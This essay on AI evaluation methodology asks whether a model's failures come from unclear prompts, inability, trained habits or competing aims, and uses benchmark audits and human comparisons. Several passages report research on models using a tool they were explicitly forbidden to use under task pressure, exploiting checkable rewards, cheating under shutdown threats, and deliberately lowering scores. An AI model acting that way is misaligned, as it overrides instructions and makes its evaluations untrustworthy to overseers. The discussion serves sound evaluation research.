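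When a model has a clear instruction and has understood it, there are three plausible reasons for it to do something else.

**The model may be unable to act on the instruction.** A person asked to name the ink colour when the word "red" is printed in blue understands the request but still sometimes says "red". Codex may likewise have understood its instruction but been unable to follow it when the prompt contained three buggy solutions. This explanation is most plausible when obeying takes skill, as writing correct code does. It is much less plausible for a prohibition, because an agent can obey one by leaving something alone, though it might still lose track of the rule during a long task.

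**A trained habit may conflict with the instructions.** Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open models. One model in each pair had received further training, mostly on problems that a program can check. This training raised the rate of exploitation by 32% to 170%. Both models in a pair saw the same prompts, so the difference can't come from missing information. Some of the difference may come from ability, since the models without this training had more trouble getting far enough in complicated tasks to exploit anything.

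Habits can also depend on superficial cues. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) gave agents two tools for finishing a task and explicitly warned them against using one. OpenAI's o4-mini's score for choosing the forbidden tool was 15.8% when the tool's name sounded harmful and 59.3% when it sounded harmless. The warning and the description of what the tool did were the same in both cases. A competent reader who understood the warning would avoid the tool whatever its name, so o4-mini's restraint seems to have depended partly on alarming words.

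**The model may be pursuing a competing aim**, such as finishing the task or getting a high score. An aim here means only a result that the model's behaviour tends to bring about, even when the model has to change its methods. In Sehwag and colleagues' setup, finishing the task conflicted with following the instructions, because the permitted tool always returned an error and only the forbidden one could complete the task. The models used the forbidden tool more often as messages increased the pressure to finish. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score reached 79.0%.

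Inability doesn't explain that result well. The agents had been told that the errors came from the system, not their own calls, and they could have obeyed the warning by reporting that the task was blocked. But pressure doesn't always have this effect. Ozer and Nti told some agents that they had failed repeatedly or might be shut down, and found no reliable increase in cheating after correcting for the number of comparisons.

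It can also be hard to tell a competing aim from a habit, because a single broken rule is consistent with either. A model that has often been rewarded for finishing tasks may keep trying to finish them because it is adjusting its methods to reach that result, or because an unfinished task triggers a habitual routine.

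## How can the three explanations be told apart in a given case?

Suppose a researcher has one prompt that fails and another that works. Five tests can help to explain the first failure:

1. Give the original prompt to people.
2. Replace the examples with an explicit instruction.
3. Score the answers without regard to their format.
4. Ask the model to restate the task.
5. Vary the incentive while keeping the information the same.

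The order of the checks matters because a low score is weak evidence about a model's ability or willingness until the researcher knows that the prompt was clear and the scoring was fair.

### Give people the original prompt

The people tested should see only the failing prompt, word for word. If nearly all of them answer correctly, the prompt contained enough information, but if their answers are split, something was missing. In the AmbiBench experiments, for example, people scored about 50% on prompts that hid the relevant feature.

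People sometimes get a clear question wrong. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, they readily answer "two" without noticing that the story is about Noah. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Deflating Deflationism* that early or smaller language models often made the same mistake. A researcher who only counted wrong answers might conclude that the question was unclear. Showing people the intended answer afterwards helps distinguish a slip from an unclear question. Someone who overlooked the name will usually admit the slip, while someone who was asked only to sort a list of names, and sorted it by first name, will object that nobody mentioned surnames.

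The same prompt can also reach people and models in different forms. People see every letter of "strawberry", but a model may receive the word as three chunks, "str", "aw" and "berry". Grzankowski and colleagues argue that if the model then miscounts the letter r, the failure is closer to a problem of perception than one of reasoning. People would answer correctly, which shows that the question is clear but not that the model received the letters in a form it could use.

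### Did people and models take the same test?

Psychologists have long had to account for differences between what a creature knows and what it does in an experiment. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, calls the knowledge "competence" and the behaviour "performance". Infants, for example, drop their favourite toys as if they didn't know that objects fall. But they stare longer at a puppet show in which an object floats unsupported than at one in which it rests on a surface. Apparently they do know that things fall, and their poor control of their hands hid that knowledge.

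Removing such an obstacle can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees can't produce the sounds of English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, to use sign language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the grammar, which makes it safer to conclude that he lacked the ability.

Firestone argues that people and machines should be compared under the same constraints, or at least under constraints that suit them equally well. Experiments on language models often break this rule unintentionally, because human participants usually get a briefing and some practice that the model doesn't get.

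One such case involves sentences with nested clauses, such as "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are old", where "are" has to agree with "keys" and not with the nearer nouns. Lakretz and colleagues found in 2022 that people did better than language models on difficult sentences of this type. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe how Lampinen re-examined this comparison in 2023. The people had received substantial instructions, training and feedback, while the models were tested zero-shot. Lampinen added a few examples to the models' prompts to roughly match the people's training. The models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences nested more deeply than any the people had seen.

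The models' zero-shot failure was therefore poor evidence that they couldn't track the grammar. The examples may have shown the models what the task was, or they may have helped in some other way, and the same is true of the training that people received. To find out whether the zero-shot prompt was unclear, someone would have to give it to people with no training.

Millière and Rathkopf think that researchers readily accept that a model can pass a test without the ability it is supposed to measure, but seldom consider that a model can fail despite having that ability. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) raises a related worry that researchers may dismiss people's grammatical slips as performance errors while expecting near-perfect accuracy from a model.

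A sympathetic researcher could explain away any failure. Millière and Rathkopf accept an extra demand as an excuse only if it lowers performance and is conceptually independent of the ability in question. This criterion can be hard to apply. In one type of letter puzzle, ABC becomes ABE and the model has to change MNO in the same way. Models did worse when Lewis and Mitchell shuffled the alphabet, and they concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting, which models do badly without a tool.

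The reply is reasonable, but finding a letter's place in the new alphabet is arguably part of solving the puzzle. Writing each letter's position into the prompt would be more useful than arguing about what counts as part of the puzzle. If the models still failed, difficulty with counting would be a poor explanation.

### When the task or the grader is at fault

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software problems, each with a report of a bug or a missing feature. A model sees the report and the existing code, and has to write a change that passes hidden tests. For a benchmark like this, experts in the human comparison also need to judge whether a good answer to the report would pass the tests.

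OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests required details of the solution that didn't matter, and in 18.8% they checked for functionality that the problem description didn't mention. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

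One report was a request for a diagram tool to read type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data a variable holds. The hidden tests imported a function called "get_annotation", a name that did not appear in the report, so a correct solution that used any other name failed. In another case, the report described one fault in a mathematical function, but the tests also covered two others that the same original change had fixed. Models often fixed the fault in the report but failed on the other two.

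Even the best engineer would have failed these problems, so the failures are not evidence of inability or unwillingness. About 82 of the 500 problems are flawed, which puts a rough ceiling of around 84% on scores. The best models had already reached 80.9%.

Some models could pass even flawed problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One required a setting called "edit_only", which the report didn't clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the setting from the software's release notes, which it had seen in training. So a model passing a task doesn't prove that the task was clear.

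OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then found similar problems in it. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated pipeline with a final human check classified 200 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks as broken, while a separate group of engineers classified 249 as broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

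The second audit distinguished real gaps from ambiguity that a programmer could resolve by studying nearby code. This is the right distinction, and it matches the difference between the bare list of names and the list for a bibliography. But the engineers saw the tests and the reference solution as well as the problem statement, and people who already know the required name can easily misjudge how hard it would have been to guess. The evidence would be stronger if some engineers attempted the tasks without seeing the tests.

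Graders can also be too lenient. Some of the tests in SWE-Bench Pro covered so little that an incomplete solution could pass. The pipeline found this problem in 4.1% of the tasks, and the engineers named it as the most common issue in 9.4%. The best pass rate had reached 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. A model with that score must have passed at least 56 of the 200 tasks the pipeline flagged, even if it solved all 531 others. Lenient tests could explain about 30 of those 56 passes. For the rest, unless the pipeline was wrong to flag the tasks, the model either guessed what the tests required or already had that information.

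### Replace the examples with an instruction

In the second test, the researcher replaces the examples with a written instruction that states what they seem to convey, as Long and colleagues did with the permitted answers. If the instruction helps as much as the examples did, the examples were probably supplying information. If the examples help much more, they may show the model a method, or the model may copy patterns better than it follows written rules, as Llama 2 seemed to. Examples with random labels are a useful extra control.

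An instruction can give too much help. "Sort by surname" only identifies the task, but "compare the last word on each line, letter by letter" also gives a method. Testing both on people won't reveal the difference, because people can sort names well with either. The researcher has to specify what counts as a right answer without explaining how to find it.

The comparison is also unfair if one prompt has had more tuning than the other. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (2021), Perez, Kiela and Cho questioned how researchers had chosen the prompts that produced impressive results from a handful of examples. A prompt might contain only five examples, but researchers had often chosen its wording by testing several versions on a much larger set of labelled questions, which nobody could do with only five labelled examples.

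Perez, Kiela and Cho tested nine models, from 82 million parameters up to the largest GPT-3, on recalling facts such as a person's birthplace. Each type of fact had about 12 candidate wordings. When they chose a wording using only five examples, for instance by checking how well four of them helped the model predict the fifth, accuracy was 5 to 7 points lower than with the wording that did best on the test questions. Choosing this way closed only 20% to 40% of the gap between an average wording and the best one. With the largest GPT-3, this method picked the best wording 21% of the time, compared with 9% for a random choice.

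Part of such a gap can be luck. Suppose 12 wordings of a few-shot prompt all have a true accuracy of 70%, and a researcher tries each on a different set of 100 questions. The best score will be about 77% on average, although no wording is better than the others. If the researcher compares that 77% with a single zero-shot prompt that scored 70%, the examples will appear to have added 7 points.

Researchers can rule out luck by trying equally many wordings with and without examples, choosing between them on one set of questions, and reporting the scores on another. The chosen wording may still be better for reasons unrelated to clarity. Perez and colleagues note that small changes to a prompt, even a single comma, can affect how well a model does without making the task any clearer.

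### Were the required names in the prompt?

The dispute over a July 2026 benchmark is about whether its prompts left something out. TLA+ is a language for specifying how a system, such as a distributed database, should behave. A program called a model checker examines every state the system can reach and reports whether the system has certain properties. *TLA+-Bench* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) gave models English descriptions of 100 systems and ran the specifications they wrote through this checker. A fixed configuration file listed what to check and referred to parts of the specification by name. If a model had used different names, the checker couldn't run its specification.

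GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 produced 300 specifications, of which 30 were correct. Of the 270 failures, 64% were classified as having names that didn't match the configuration. Bisharat and colleagues use this figure to argue that their descriptions "are not the bottleneck". They reason that a model that writes a well-formed specification with the wrong names has clearly understood the description.

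The model has probably understood how the system behaves, but it could have used the right names only if the prompt contained them. The prompts included neither the configuration nor a list of the names it used. The descriptions kept many of the original names, so only some were missing.

The benchmark's own worked example, a 12-hour clock, shows how this could go wrong. The description names the variable for the hour, "hr", and two formulas, "HCini" and "HCnxt". The configuration also expects the main formula to have the name "HC", which the description never mentions. The general instructions in the prompt told models to include "Spec", the usual name for such a formula. One model did so, and the checker rejected its specification, although the logic of its clock matched the reference. (It had also declared a constant that the configuration didn't set. The prompt had asked for constants,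 but a careful reader might have realised that this clock needed none.)

A competent reader would have made the first of these mistakes too, so at least some of the 64% came from missing information. Bisharat and colleagues give two other arguments, but neither rules this out. The first is that the descriptions must contain enough information because 19 of the 100 tasks were solved by at least one model. But no model solved the other 81, and models could have solved even those 19 by guessing a conventional name or remembering the original specification, since all 19 came from public collections. The second is that different models solved different tasks from the same descriptions. This would also happen if the models were guessing names and some guessed better than others.

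The team also checked the descriptions by hand and judged 83% of those used in the experiment to be fully faithful. The reviewers could tell whether a description was accurate because they read it next to the original specification, but their judgements don't show which names someone would choose after reading only the prompt.

A better test is to add the names, which Bisharat and colleagues also did. The share of correct specifications rose from 10.0% to 18.7% across the three models, and from 16% to 26% for Claude Opus 4.5, the best of them. Missing names therefore caused some of the failures, but more than 80% of the attempts still failed with the names supplied. In the first round, 174 specifications had failed because of wrong names, yet the second round produced only 26 more correct ones. Most of those 174 would probably have failed for some other reason if the checker had been able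 to run them.

Bisharat and colleagues' conclusion is about half right. The descriptions seem to explain the systems well enough, and writing correct TLA+ is clearly hard for these models. But the 64% figure is evidence that the prompt was also holding the models back. Bisharat and colleagues come close to saying this elsewhere in the paper, where they attribute much of the failure to difficulty recovering names rather than modelling the system.

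### Score the answer without its format

In the third test, the researcher scores answers only on whether they are right, not on their format. A person can read the replies that a program rejected, or the researcher can compare the probabilities the model gives to the possible answers. If the score rises a lot, the model could do more of the task than the original score showed. To tell whether the model lacked information, the researcher then checks whether the prompt stated the format.

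Millière and Rathkopf describe a clear example from Hu and Frank. One way to test a model's grammar is to show it "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and ask it to reply with 1 or 2 for the better sentence. Another is to compare the probabilities the model assigns to the two sentences. The second method gives different, often better, results. To answer the question, a model has to make an explicit judgement about grammar and match it to a number. It can write grammatical sentences without doing either.

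Comparing probabilities can also overstate a model's ability, because it restricts the choice to answers that the researcher has supplied. Firestone describes a related experiment on images that look like meaningless patterns to people but that image-recognition programs confidently label "crossword puzzle" or "armadillo". The programs have to choose from a fixed list, and when people had to choose from a few labels on that list, they agreed with the programs more often than chance would predict. Nobody thought the pattern was a crossword puzzle, but that was the best option available. Similarly, a language model may prefer "positive" to "negative" for a review when it would have written something quite different if it could give any answer.

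The method can also underestimate a model. For example, measuring only the probability of the final number in an arithmetic problem gives the model no room to write out its working.

Reading the rejected replies by hand avoids both problems, but the reader then has to decide what to accept. An automatic check can also be too lenient. Of the 30 specifications marked correct in TLA+-Bench, nine described a system that never left its starting state, and another nine passed only a check on the type or form of the data. Bisharat and colleagues count only 12 of the 30 as substantive passes.

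### Ask the model to restate the task

If the prompt was clear to people and the grader was fair, the next step is to find out whether the model knew what the user wanted, and the simplest way is to ask it. For example, a user might ask a model to sort names for a bibliography. If the model says the user wants them sorted by surname but sorts them by first name anyway, missing information is a poor explanation for the failure. If it says the user wants them sorted by first name, it has misunderstood a request that most people would understand, which is a form of inability.

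Researchers should ask the model to restate the task in a separate copy of the conversation. A model that has just written "the user wants surnames" is more likely to sort by surname, so asking in the same conversation can remove the failure they are trying to explain. Even in a separate copy, the question may lead the model to consider something it didn't consider while sorting. A correct restatement therefore shows that the model could work out the task from the prompt, but doesn't prove that it had done so when it failed.

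A wrong restatement of the task is also weak evidence. Describing a task is an extra demand, like judging sentences in Hu and Frank's experiment, and a model may do a task correctly without being able to describe it. Base models are especially hard to test this way because they may continue the question instead of answering it.

Some restatements are right by luck, so the researcher needs prompts from users who want different things. The narrower reading of the Codex paper's second condition also requires this. A restatement shouldn't count as correct if it only repeats the prompt's words or mentions a relevant fact. Choi and Kwon's comprehension check measured roughly whether a response mentioned a relevant fact.

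### Change the incentive and nothing else

Inability and unwillingness are hardest to separate when the model seems to understand the task. Animal researchers face the same difficulty when they test whether an animal recognises itself in a mirror. They put a mark on its body and see whether it tries to remove it. As Millière and Rathkopf point out, an animal may recognise itself and not care about the mark, so the natural next step is to give it a reason to care.

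A researcher can keep the task the same and change the stated stakes. In one version of the prompt, the researcher might write that a wrong answer will cause real harm, and in another that nobody will use the answer. If the model does much better when the stakes are higher, it could have done better on the low-stakes version, which supports unwillingness as the explanation. If its performance doesn't change, inability becomes more likely.

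A null result from adding an incentive to a prompt is hard to interpret because nobody knows what works as an incentive for a model. Firestone notes that psychologists match rewards to their subjects, giving children stickers and adults money, because offering money to a rat would reveal nothing about how rats learn. A model may not treat a sentence about harm as relevant or true. Pressure likewise changed agents' behaviour in some experiments but not in others.

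A positive result can mislead in two ways. First, words about incentives can also clarify the task. "A strict examiner will mark this" suggests that the user wants full working and a careful layout, so the answer might improve only because the request is clearer. The researcher can check this by giving both versions of the prompt to people and seeing whether they understand the task differently. Second, a model may write a longer answer when the stakes seem high, and the extra working may be what helps. Setting the same length limit for both answers removes most of this effect.

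Threatening a model with something bad if it scores well is even riskier. Suppose a model's score falls when it is told in the prompt that developers will withdraw any model that gets more than half of the questions right. The model can evidently lower its score, but this doesn't show that it was doing so in the original test. It may also have taken the warning as a hint that the user wanted wrong answers.

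A short period of training that rewards right answers is a stronger incentive than any sentence in a prompt. As with the Codex paper's test of ability, if a little of this training removes the failure on new questions, that suggests the model could already do most of the task. If it takes a lot, the training may have taught the model how to do the task.

### A worked case

Suppose a model and a group of people take the same test, with these made-up results:

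| Prompt | Model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 40% | 50% |
| With an explicit instruction | 70% | 98% |
| With the instruction and examples | 75% | Not tested |

The human scores show that the original prompt was unclear. People could do the task almost perfectly once they knew what it was, but without the instruction they were right only half the time. Adding the same instruction raised the model's score by 30 points, and the best explanation for most of that gain is that the instruction supplied missing information.

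A rough calculation supports this. If people do the task correctly 98% of the time when they understand it, and the wrong reading always leads to a wrong answer, their score of 50% suggests that they chose the intended reading about 51% of the time. The model scored 70% with the instruction. If it had chosen the intended reading as often as people did, it would have scored 0.51 × 70%, or about 36%, on the original prompt, and it actually scored 40%. The unclear prompt could therefore explain the drop from 70% to 40% without the model having been less willing to do the task.

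The instruction might still have done more than clarify the task. If it mentioned a method, it might have given the model help that people wouldn't have needed, and part of the 30 points would then be due to the model's inability. The researcher can check by shortening the instruction until it only identifies the task and testing the model again.

The examples added a further 5 points, but they had little missing information to supply, because people had at most 2 points left to gain after the instruction. The examples may have shown the model the expected format or a method, or they may have had no effect. With a separate set of 200 questions for each prompt, a difference of 5 points is only slightly larger than its standard error of about 4.5 points. If the researcher tried a dozen sets of examples and reported the best, the gain is even weaker evidence that the examples helped.

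That leaves 25 failures in every 100 questions. Perhaps two of these are due to faulty questions, since people missed about that many. The model's three percentages aren't enough to tell whether the others are due to format, inability or unwillingness, so the later tests are needed. Suppose someone reads the failed answers and finds that eight of the 25 were right but in the wrong format. Suppose also that the model restates the task correctly nearly every time, and that raising the stakes makes no difference. Inability would then be the most likely explanation for the remaining 15, though the model might not respond to that incentive. If raising the stakes had recovered ten of the 15 without changing the length of the answers or how people understood the task, unwillingness would be more likely for those ten.

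The human scores matter more to this diagnosis than any of the model's. If people had scored 97% on the original prompt and 98% with the instruction, missing information would have explained almost none of the model's 30-point gain, even with the same model results. The researcher would then have to ask why the model needed to be told something that people could work out from the original prompt.
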